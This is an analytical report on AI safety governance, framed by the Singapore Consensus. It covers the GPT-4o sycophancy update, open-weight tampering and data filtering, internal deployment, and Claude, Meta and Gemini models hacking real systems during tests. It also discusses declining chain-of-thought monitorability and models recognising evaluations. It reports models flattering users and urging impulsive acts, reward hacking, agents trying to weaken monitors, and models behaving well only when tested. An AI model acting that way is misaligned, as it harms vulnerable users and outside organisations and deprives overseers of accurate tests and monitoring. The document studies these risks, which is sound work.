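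The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that when one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot said the idea had potential. Their *New York Times* investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. More worryingly, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

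### A reward for pleasing people

For each GPT-4o update, OpenAI did new post-training, including reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users liked it.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This data is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them.

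The update also included fresher data and changes to the chatbot's memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.8. The total reward is a weighted average of the two scores:

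| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.66 | 0.56 | Candour |
| 32% | 0.636 | 0.596 | Candour |
| 44% | 0.612 | 0.632 | Flattery |

The answers tie when the weight is 40%. If the weight starts at 20% and two changes each raise it by 12 points, engineers who test the changes separately will find nothing wrong, because each change alone raises the weight to only 32%. The problem appears only when they combine the changes, which raises the weight to 44%.

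### What the tests showed

OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness | Generally good | None specifically tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Among the best-scoring candidates | Mostly about malicious users, with some questions on suicide and health |
| Trial with a small number of users | They liked it and were more likely to return daily | Measured approval and use, not welfare |
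| Hands-on testing by experts | Some thought the model felt slightly off | OpenAI gave their doubts less weight than the numbers |

Accounts differ on what the experts noticed. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy in this version. If they are right, OpenAI staff had identified the problem as sycophancy before the release.

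OpenAI chose the favourable results from users over its testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

### Release and withdrawal

The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained right away. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

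OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials looked good, and sometimes offer new versions to volunteers first. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations. OpenAI had expected the April update to be subtle, so it had said little about it in the release notes.

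The rollback only partly solved the problem. OpenAI's staff called the withdrawn version HH and its replacement, which dated from late March, GG. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic. But GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains.

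### One update, every area

The steps in this episode fall under all the areas of the Singapore Consensus, although some of them changed place between editions:

| Date in 2025 | Step | Place in the Singapore Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | OpenAI adds user ratings to the reward signals | Development: specification |
| Before 24 April | Engineers combine this with other changes in post-training | Development: design |
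| Before 24 April | Tests and trials do not measure sycophancy | Risk assessment: evaluations |
| By 24 April | OpenAI decides to release the update despite testers' doubts | Risk assessment: safety within the organisation |
| 25–27 April | Users complain and OpenAI watches early use | Monitoring: control in 2025, control and resilience in 2026 |
| 27–29 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt and restores GG | Incident response: control in 2025, resilience in 2026 |
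| 2 May | OpenAI announces changes to its procedures | Risk assessment: safety within the organisation |

The first row is debatable because OpenAI already had a written specification, the Model Spec, that explicitly discouraged sycophancy. By that standard the specification was sound, and the failure was in design and verification, because OpenAI trained a model that broke the rule and had no test to detect it. This is almost the reverse of the Ariane 5 accident, in which the supplier correctly followed a faulty specification.

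The reward signals, however, were also a specification in practice, because they determined which behaviour training strengthened. OpenAI therefore had two specifications, the written one for people and the reward signals for the model, and they conflicted on flattery. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025) treats the general problem as one of specification, warning that a chatbot trained to say things users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions.

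The change to the system prompt is also hard to assign to a single stage. It fits the glossary's definition of control, but it was part of OpenAI's response to an incident.

### The loop from use back to training

A table in date order makes the update look like a line from training to withdrawal. In fact, some of what went into the training had come from people using ChatGPT, so a later stage for one version was an early stage for the next:

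1. OpenAI releases a version of the chatbot.
2. People rate its answers, and some give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.
3. OpenAI uses the ratings as a reward signal, so the next version learns to agree more often.
4. In a trial, users prefer the more agreeable version and return to it more often.
5. OpenAI releases that version, and its users produce the next set of ratings.

User approval influenced both the model's training and the choice of which version to release. This made the trial a poor check on the training, because a model that had learned to win approval would do well in a test of approval. The two steps belonged to different stages but shared a weakness, like the layers of defence in Dung and Mai's arithmetic.

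Both editions of the Singapore Consensus discuss AI usage data mainly as a source of information about AI's effects and risks. At OpenAI, user feedback also changed the product. A research programme on monitoring could improve the collection of such data without examining how the developer then uses it in training.

OpenAI's first planned remedy was to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people enjoy briefly and then find annoying. It may help less when someone grows dependent on the chatbot but remains satisfied. The remedy's effect depends largely on how OpenAI measures satisfaction, because frequent return visits can indicate either usefulness or dependence.

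Users' reactions can also shape the next version through management decisions. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality.

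### How the two editions file the problem

The first Singapore meeting took place the day after the update reached all users. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, contributed to the resulting document, the Singapore Consensus. The Consensus appeared six days after OpenAI's longer account but does not mention the update.

It does cover most parts of the problem. The 2026 edition covers more of them and uses the April update as an example:

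| Part of the problem | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that learn to pander to users | Specification (2.1.1) | Specification (2.1) |
| Correcting sycophancy in a trained model | Model editing (2.2.4) | No entry |
| Harmful behaviour that tests miss | Dangerous capabilities and propensities (1.6) | System evaluations (1.1), with the April update as an example |
| Trials of effects on mental health | Field tests (1.2.1) | Downstream impacts (1.3) |
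| Getting concerns to people who can act on them | System safety (1.4) | System safety (1.2) |
| Noticing vulnerable users | No entry | User monitoring (4.1) |
| Responding to incidents | Control (3.1.2) and resilience (3.3) | Resilience (4.2) |

The most important addition is the search for vulnerable users. The 2025 edition focused on malicious users, as OpenAI did at the time. OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. The company did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress, so it was not looking for users who were becoming delusional.

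The 2026 edition's example illustrates the limits of testing. A model can behave worse than anything testers find, so tests tend to underestimate severe risks. This is true, but the April failure was easier to prevent than the example suggests, because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, whereas its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

The policy index in the 2026 edition lists mental health under six subsections (1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 2.1, 4.1 and 4.2). None of them is about design, the stage that includes post-training, when OpenAI combined changes it had tested separately.

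### A missing check or a missing owner

One reading is that dividing the work into stages helped, because OpenAI could go through its launch process step by step and find that it lacked a test for sycophancy. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had criticised the company's first explanation as thin, but he compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The remedies in the second explanation were specific enough for outsiders to ask later whether OpenAI had carried them out.

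But a sycophancy test might not have stopped the release. OpenAI explained that, under its procedure at the time, it used tests for related problems such as hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. It could have treated a bad sycophancy score as one more concern to weigh against user satisfaction. Its promise to let such problems block a release was therefore at least as important as the new test.

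The other reading is that nobody was responsible for the whole problem. Several groups at OpenAI each had a part of it:

- The product team followed how often people came back.
- Model Behavior looked after the chatbot's tone and raised doubts about HH.
- Safety testers concentrated on malicious users.
- Researchers studied emotional reliance, but their work had not become part of the launch process.
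- Investigators looked for crime and foreign influence.

Turley oversaw the update, but neither of OpenAI's accounts names anyone responsible for its effects on vulnerable people across training, testing and use. Such a person could have connected the testers' doubts with the puzzling emails that Altman and other leaders received in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

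The return to GG is the best evidence for this second reading. OpenAI knew about the sycophancy by then, so a missing test cannot explain the choice. Somebody had to weigh better mathematics and coding against the welfare of some users, and a list of checks does not settle that trade-off.

A company with no formal launch process could just as easily favour a product that people use more, so the stages did not create this conflict. But they did allow each group to do its own job reasonably well while the chatbot became less safe. An owner would have made little difference without the authority to delay a release.

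OpenAI later moved some way towards joint ownership. In June 2025, Heidecke presented his team's work on protecting vulnerable users to the rest of the company. OpenAI began searching for discussions of suicide and self-harm, and alerting parents whose children indicate plans to hurt themselves. It also set up a council of outside experts on mental health and human-computer interaction. These measures cover development, monitoring and response, but the October goal of more daily users shows that commercial pressure remained.

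This problem fits most naturally under system safety in the Singapore Consensus. Its 2026 edition says that audits of safety within organisations are uncommon. An auditor could ask who is responsible for a given harm all the way from training to incident response, and whether that person can stop a launch.

### What is known about the harm

OpenAI has admitted that the April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. How much harm the update itself did is much less clear, because it was available for only a few days and ChatGPT had similar problems before it. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary from the time, argues that the update made things much worse but that ChatGPT had already been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while.

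Hill, Valentino-DeVries and their colleagues found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases show that the chatbot was involved in serious crises, but not how many of these people would have become ill anyway.

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. Another 0.15%, or 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, although the two groups may overlap. Some of these people would have had symptoms without a chatbot. Mental health professionals told the reporters that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking.

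OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied ChatGPT's emotional effects before the April update. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely or unwell may have used the chatbot more.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus is inconsistent about cause. It says in one place that language models have been "involved in" suicides, and in another that sycophantic behaviour "has led to" psychosis and suicide. The weaker wording fits the evidence above better. The Consensus also reports that GPT-4o's sycophancy led it to affirm self-harm in some users, but neither of OpenAI's two accounts of the update describes such a case.

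Lawsuits make stronger claims. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI over his death. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line to him but also discouraged him from telling his family, and that it gave him instructions for tying a noose before he took his life in April. He had begun talking to it about suicide in March, so the April update cannot explain how those conversations started. After the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) describes the company's legal responsibility for his death as a question for a jury.

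Other plaintiffs have followed. A mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*). A man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking before a suicide attempt (Carroll, 2026, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man’s suicide attempt*). In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits, one over the death of a 15-year-old. The plaintiffs still have to prove these allegations.

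There is better evidence that newer models respond more safely. Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice. It still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation, a weakness OpenAI had acknowledged after the Raine lawsuit.

To find out whether an update causes crises, a developer needs to compare similar people who use different versions. OpenAI's trial of HH made this kind of comparison, but it measured approval and return visits. Questions about mental health would help detect common effects but probably not rare ones. If 0.07% of users normally show signs of psychosis or mania, a group of 10,000 would contain about seven such people. An update that doubled the rate would raise this to 14, a difference that could easily be chance. With a million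 people in each group, the difference between 700 and 1,400 would be obvious, but by then about 700 more people would have been harmed. The 2026 edition's combination of gradual release and monitoring for vulnerable users makes sense because it lets a developer stop expanding a trial as soon as worrying cases begin to accumulate.

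## Open weights, internal use and accidents during testing: where deployment begins

The Singapore Consensus treats development as work done before deployment and control as work done afterwards. This division suits cases with a release date, such as OpenAI's sycophantic update, which the company withdrew within days.

In other cases, it is less clear when deployment begins. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control on the day of release. Companies use their strongest models internally, sometimes for months, before customers can use them. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real computer systems during tests.

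### Open weights: one chance to get it right

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter answers, block users and fix faults after release. It loses most of this control if it publishes the weights, because people who download the model can remove its filters, and the company can't see what they do with it. A business that offers the model as an online service can still add its own filters, but a person who wants to misuse the model can run it without them.

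The developer therefore has to build in safeguards before release, and society has to deal with any misuse they don't prevent. The November 2025 Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* notes that modified open-weight image generators have already become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

The 2026 Consensus estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by 3 to 12 months, which is roughly how long governments have to prepare. If a company finds in January that its new closed model could help novices make a weapon, similarly capable open models might appear between April and the following January. The estimate comes from common benchmarks and varies by ability, so the gap for any particular danger could be shorter or longer. The 2026 Consensus also warns that some developers are close to releasing open-weight models about as capable as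 the closed ones whose makers can no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse.

Safeguards added after pretraining are easy to undo. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* reported that dozens of steps of fine-tuning on harmful data were often enough (each step adjusts the weights slightly). The Key Update cites research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to reverse unlearning.

### An experiment in keeping a model ignorant

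*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model is harder to misuse if it never learned the dangerous material. It cites earlier research that found fine-tuning usually puts a thin "wrapper" over an ability instead of removing it. Further training can then bring the ability back.

Their filter first flags any training document that contains at least two keywords from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology documents. More than 90% of documents pass without needing a further check. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, can then check the flagged documents and return the harmless ones to the training data. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train a model.

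O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They left the data unfiltered for one model. For the strictest filtering, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords had flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9% in a shorter final phase.

The researchers measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. The test was flawed because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while guessing would score 25%. The researchers removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side.

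The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they matched the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps. The tenfold advantage over post-training safeguards that the 2026 Consensus reports comes from this result.

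Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly broke the post-training safeguards, but the filtered models still lacked the knowledge that had been filtered out. Many organisations adapt open models to their own work, and they could disable a weaker safeguard without noticing.

The attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, so the experiment tested the models against an attacker with fairly modest resources. The models were also small by current standards, and answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon.

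The biggest limitation is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given. When the researchers put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles how a model processes harmful material, largely prevented this. But no combination of defences worked when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper may not need the model's help.

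For a closed model, the same limitation could be useful. A company could give trusted biologists access to a database of the removed material and refuse it to everyone else. An open-weight developer can't do this, because it doesn't decide who uses the model.

The 2025 Consensus had also suggested teaching models harmless but false information about dangerous subjects. O'Brien and colleagues tried this and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. Fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents helped them exploit patterns in the test. The 2026 edition no longer lists the idea.

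Stephen Casper, who shared first authorship of this study, was also a lead writer of the 2026 Consensus. That edition cites the study when it calls curating training data a state-of-the-art way to make open-weight models resist tampering, but warns that researchers don't yet know which abilities the method works for.

### From a paragraph to a section

The 2025 Consensus covered safeguards for open-weight models in a single paragraph, plus some remarks elsewhere on tracing where models come from. In February 2026, the International AI Safety Report included a six-page section on open-weight models. The new edition of the Consensus, published that July, has a subsection on three research topics: filtering training data, unlearning that survives tampering, and testing what a model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm.

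Developers still rarely do that kind of testing. It matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model can test again after release and tighten the safeguards if the results are bad. Developers deciding whether to release open weights have to allow for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

The subsection is in the development chapter, which makes sense because the developer can do very little later. This placement also means a funder who looks under "control" for work on open weights would find almost nothing.

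### Use inside the company

With internal use, the difficulty comes earlier, before any public release. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) warned that nobody seemed to be governing the internal deployment of highly advanced systems. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour.

Their argument starts from the fact that the most capable systems exist inside a company before anywhere else. The company may have good reasons to keep them there. AI researchers are its scarcest and most valuable staff, so a model that can do their work could be worth more in-house than on sale. Selling it would also let competitors use it.

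An internal system may have weaker safeguards than a public one. Companies do research with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, including harmful ones. An internal system might also be able to read the company's code, start training runs or change the software meant to monitor it. And a company has less incentive to invest in safety when no customer will see the result.

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two risks of internal use. In the first, which they call scheming, a system hides goals that its developers didn't intend. If the company uses this system for AI research, the system could weaken the company's safety work or influence later models. In the second, the system does what it is told, and a small group gains enormous economic or political power before any government notices.

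Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the direct evidence was thin in April 2025. They knew that GPT-4 had been available inside OpenAI for six months before its release, and a voice model called Voice Engine for more than a year. A long internal period isn't necessarily reckless, since OpenAI seems to have spent some of that time on safety research with Voice Engine.

Some of what they expected has since happened. They quoted a March 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) cites a later statement by Amodei that AI was generating about 90% of Anthropic's own code.

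The 2026 Consensus reports that by July 2026 developers were using internal models throughout their organisations, including to build, evaluate and oversee new models. No one outside the companies oversaw this use. The Consensus warns that companies already find it harder to tell whether their own safety oversight works.

Under the Singapore Consensus's order of stages, when an internal AI system helps build a new model, the new model is still in development while the internal system is already in use.

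### Why internal use is filed under resilience

The 2026 Consensus put its new entry on internal deployment in the chapter on societal resilience. That is a strange place for the earliest use of a model, since resilience is mostly about coping with harm that prevention didn't stop.

The entry is placed under ecosystem monitoring because it is about how outsiders can find out what is happening inside a company, and the other topics there also involve watching the AI industry from outside. It proposes ways to measure how far companies have automated AI research, such as how researchers divide work between people and AI, how often AI systems subvert their instructions, and whether automated safety work is keeping up with automated capabilities work. It also suggests secure ways for authorities to learn about internal uses that cross legal thresholds.

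Other chapters cover the company's own part of the problem. Research on whether AI supervisors can be trusted is in the chapter on control, and research on whether alarming results reach managers who will act on them is in the chapter on risk assessment. The entry on internal deployment has a lot about visibility but little about how to make internal systems safer.

### No release date, no test date

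Lawmakers have a similar difficulty. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed or proposed laws and found that "deploy" could usually be read to include internal use. Kwon and Casper looked more closely at four frameworks from 2025 and found gaps in all of them:

| Framework | Does it cover internal use? | An important gap |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Yes, if a company puts a system into service for its own use, but not if the system is solely for scientific research | Developers decide which changes are big enough to require a new assessment |
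| California's SB 53 | Yes, with summaries every quarter | Coverage depends on undefined terms such as "extensively" |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, with summaries every quarter | It uses the same undefined terms and doesn't protect whistleblowers |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill | Enforcement begins only at external release | Purely internal systems escape enforcement |

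Kwon and Casper trace these gaps to assumptions that lawmakers took from the regulation of ordinary products, including the idea that development and deployment are "temporally distinct". Unlike an ordinary product, an internal system may have no versions or launch date. Staff fine-tune it on company data, connect it to other systems and give it new permissions, often gradually. A quarterly summary could be out of date within weeks, and there is no obvious day to test the system again.

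### Watching a system as it changes

Having outsiders present all the time is one way around this. Kwon and Casper mention American nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

Stix and colleagues propose that companies set up a board and a team to supervise decisions about internal deployment and enforce rules on who may use a system and for what. A company would also prepare a system card before internal use begins and share safety information with selected staff and government agencies. The researchers suggest that a government could offer access to energy and help with security in return.

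A permanent team can follow a system from week to week, which isn't possible with quarterly summaries. But if the team's members are all employees, outsiders will still depend on what the company chooses to tell them.

### Harm during a test

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public repository.

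Anthropic blamed the models' behavior as well as the configuration error. It judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. British government testers reported a separate incident involving a Claude model.

Other companies had similar accidents. In August, CNN reported that Meta had confirmed a case (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). In September, the *Indian Express* reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*).

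These tests affected organisations that had presumably never agreed to take part. Yet they weren't deployment in either of the usual senses, because the models weren't serving customers or doing useful work for the company.

In the Singapore Consensus, risk assessment informs companies' decisions about deployment. That order makes sense only if a company can find out how dangerous a model is before the model can hurt anyone. Thorough testing makes this harder because evaluators, to avoid underestimating a risk, may test a version without refusal training, give it extra tools or retrain it to be harmful. The tested model can then be more dangerous than the one customers will get, so it needs especially good containment.

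Neither edition covers containment under risk assessment. The 2025 edition puts it in its section on control, and the 2026 edition discusses sandboxing in its section on development. The research they describe on secure evaluation infrastructure mainly aims to protect developers and evaluators from each other, which is a different engineering problem from protecting outsiders from the test. The Key Update comes closer, since it says that developers apply filters and monitors both when they evaluate a model and when they release it in a product.

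Medical researchers have long recognised that a test can injure people. Kwon and Casper note that American drug companies must give regulators detailed trial plans and results before and during testing. The Consensus recommends a cautious start for studies of chatbots and mental health. That approach would also suit tests of hacking ability, where a developer could check that the test environment is sealed before putting a capable model in it.

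### Are the stages really functions?

A defender of the Singapore Consensus could reply that its areas are functions that people can carry out at any time. A company can control a model during a test and assess it again after release. The glossaries of both editions support this reading. In them, control starts once a system has been *created*, although the introductions place it after deployment.

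The glossary's definition of control covers a monitor that stops a test when the model reaches the real internet, as well as one that watches an internal research agent. It can also cover models with open weights, since control is still possible for them, though not by the developer.

This is mostly right as a way of organising research. A technique for stopping a runaway agent works in much the same way in a test, an internal project or a product, so funding three separate lines of work on it would be wasteful.

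If assessment and control can happen at any time, "before deployment" and "after deployment" no longer mean anything definite. That is a problem for lawmakers, who have to specify when a duty begins, and for companies, which have to know which checks must be finished before their staff can use a new model. It also makes checks easy to put off.

It would be clearer to name the events that give a model new ways to cause harm:

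| Event | Who is newly exposed | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The model gets access to real networks during a test | Outsiders who may not know about the test | Stop the test, but not undo all the damage |
| Staff start using the model for their work | The company and, through later models, its future users | Withdraw the model, but its code and research may already be in use |
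| Customers use it through the company's servers | Users and the public | Filter, monitor, update or withdraw it |
| The company publishes the weights | Anyone | Warn people and release a safer version, but not recall the old one |

Internal use and the publication of weights can each have their own conditions. Stix and colleagues propose that companies should test highly capable systems for scheming before staff start using them. The equivalent for published weights would be to test what the model can do after malicious fine-tuning.

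This leaves some ambiguity. The events can happen in a different order, or several can happen on the same day, and when an internal system gains permissions gradually, Kwon and Casper's question of which change is big enough to count still applies. But a company can record the day it first gave a model access to the internet or to its own training code more easily than it can settle whether either event was deployment.

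## Written reasoning and recognised tests: when one stage undermines another

Even when a company can say exactly which stage it has reached, its work at that stage can affect how much it learns at another. Two problems of this kind became more pressing during 2026. To test and supervise models, developers read the reasoning that models write, but how they train a model affects whether its reasoning is useful for these purposes. Models also increasingly recognise tests, so good results may be a poor guide to their behaviour in real use.

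### Why testers and monitors read the same text

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to repair a program, and the program then passes every automatic test. Passing doesn't show whether the agent fixed the fault or exploited a flaw in the tests, but the agent's chain of thought, its written reasoning, may. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* describes a model that stated "let's hack" and then found solutions that passed the tests without solving the intended problems.

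Before release, testers can read this text to learn why a model passed or failed. After release, a monitor, often a second AI model, can read it while the agent works and block harmful actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, calls this a unique opportunity for safety because people can look for bad intentions in language they understand.

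Both uses require the reasoning to be legible and faithful. Testers can check faithfulness by asking the same question with and without a hint, then seeing whether the hint changes the answer and whether the reasoning mentions it. A monitor usually sees each task only once, so monitoring largely relies on the assumption that the reasoning is faithful. Its value therefore depends on earlier experiments that tested this assumption.

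The 2025 edition put chain of thought under verification, where testing fits, and the 2026 edition moved it to control, where monitoring fits. Neither edition explains its choice, but practice changed between them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is now common for a language model to review an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. The 2025 chapter on control had already named unfaithful reasoning as a research problem for monitoring, so the move mostly gave more prominence to one of two existing uses. The other use, testing, lost prominence because the 2026 section on verification no longer mentions chain of thought.

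### A training decision that weakens a later safeguard

Training a model on a monitor's verdicts can make the monitor less reliable, so a decision during development can determine whether a safeguard works after release. The team may see fewer alarms and conclude that the model has improved when the monitor has got worse, because either change would reduce the number of alarms. OpenAI had a similar problem with its sycophantic ChatGPT update, which it trained on user approval and then judged by user approval.

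The two editions of the Consensus put this warning in different places. In 2025, the section on specification described the "let's hack" example and what happened when the developer trained the model against such plans, and the entry on chain of thought referred back to it. The 2026 section on specification keeps the example but leaves out the training against such plans. The warning is now in the chapter on control, although the people who design training need it most.

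Readable reasoning can also decline without anyone intending it. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's model card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the model's chain of thought. OpenAI told Axios that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was not deliberate (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026).

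One possible reason is that stronger models need to write less. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out any steps. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, says that Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A monitor that reads only written reasoning can detect little when a model completes a task without writing any.

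According to the same report, Google DeepMind acknowledged a decline in its Gemini 4 Argon model. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after it told them a monitor was watching, so even the presence of a safeguard can affect the evidence it relies on.

Monitoring still works, though. When some of OpenAI's agents tried to weaken the monitoring of their work, their reasoning remained transparent. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when a harmful task requires a lot of reasoning. But its researchers see no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

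UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The institute now measures this before release, which is a form of risk assessment. Monitorability itself comes largely from development, and the safeguard that depends on it belongs to control. A developer could require a minimum level of monitorability for release, but it would have to plan for that during training.

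### What the 2026 documents say about recognised tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The 2025 Consensus mentioned it only in a clause of an entry on corrigibility and theoretical research on agents, noting that some systems already behaved differently when they inferred that they were in a simulation.

By 2026, models' ability to recognise tests had become a central concern. The 2026 Consensus cites the International AI Safety Report's warning that this ability makes tests less reliable, and gives the topic its own entry under risk assessment. The entry's main example is Apollo Research's outside evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 4.6. Apollo concluded that its results could not offer reliable evidence of the model's alignment because the model so often stated that it might be in a test.

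The entry proposes removing the cues that reveal a test, designing tests that are harder to game, watching for suspicious behaviour during tests, and building controls that future systems would find hard to evade. It also cautions that nobody knows how reliably future models will recognise a well-designed test.

UK AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. 凤凰网科技 reported that in 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

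To measure how well the model recognises tests, researchers also need to know how often it suspects a test when there isn't one. A model that raises the possibility in 96% of tests might raise it just as often with real customers, in which case it can't tell the two apart. The figure also doesn't show whether the suspicion changed what the model did.

### Two failures instead of twenty

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers can underestimate how often it misbehaves. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real cases. If it behaved the same way in tests, 1,000 tests would show about 20 failures. Now suppose it recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of those. It would fail about 2 of the other 100, so the testers would estimate a failure rate of 0.2%, a tenth of the real one.

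The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The model always behaves well when it recognises a test.
- In tests it doesn't recognise, it misbehaves exactly as often as in real use.
- It never mistakes real use for a test.
- The testers notice every failure.

Under these assumptions, the expected number of failures is the number of tests × the real failure rate × the share of tests the model doesn't recognise. For 1,000 tests and a real rate of 2%, this gives:

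| Tests recognised | Tests that can reveal a failure | Expected failures | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 20 | Practically zero |
| 50% | 500 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 90% | 100 | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.2 | 82% |

The table also shows how a developer could mistake better test recognition for better behaviour. If one version of the model recognises half the tests and the next recognises 90%, failures in testing drop from 10 to 2. The new version would look five times safer even though customers would see no difference.

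Running more tests of the same kind doesn't fix this, because ten thousand tests would show about 20 failures, which is still 0.2%. If the testers knew which tests the model had recognised, they could set those aside and count 2 failures in the remaining 100. That gives the right answer, 2%, but with much less certainty. By the usual 95% standard, 2 failures in 100 are compatible with a real rate of about 0.2% to 7%.

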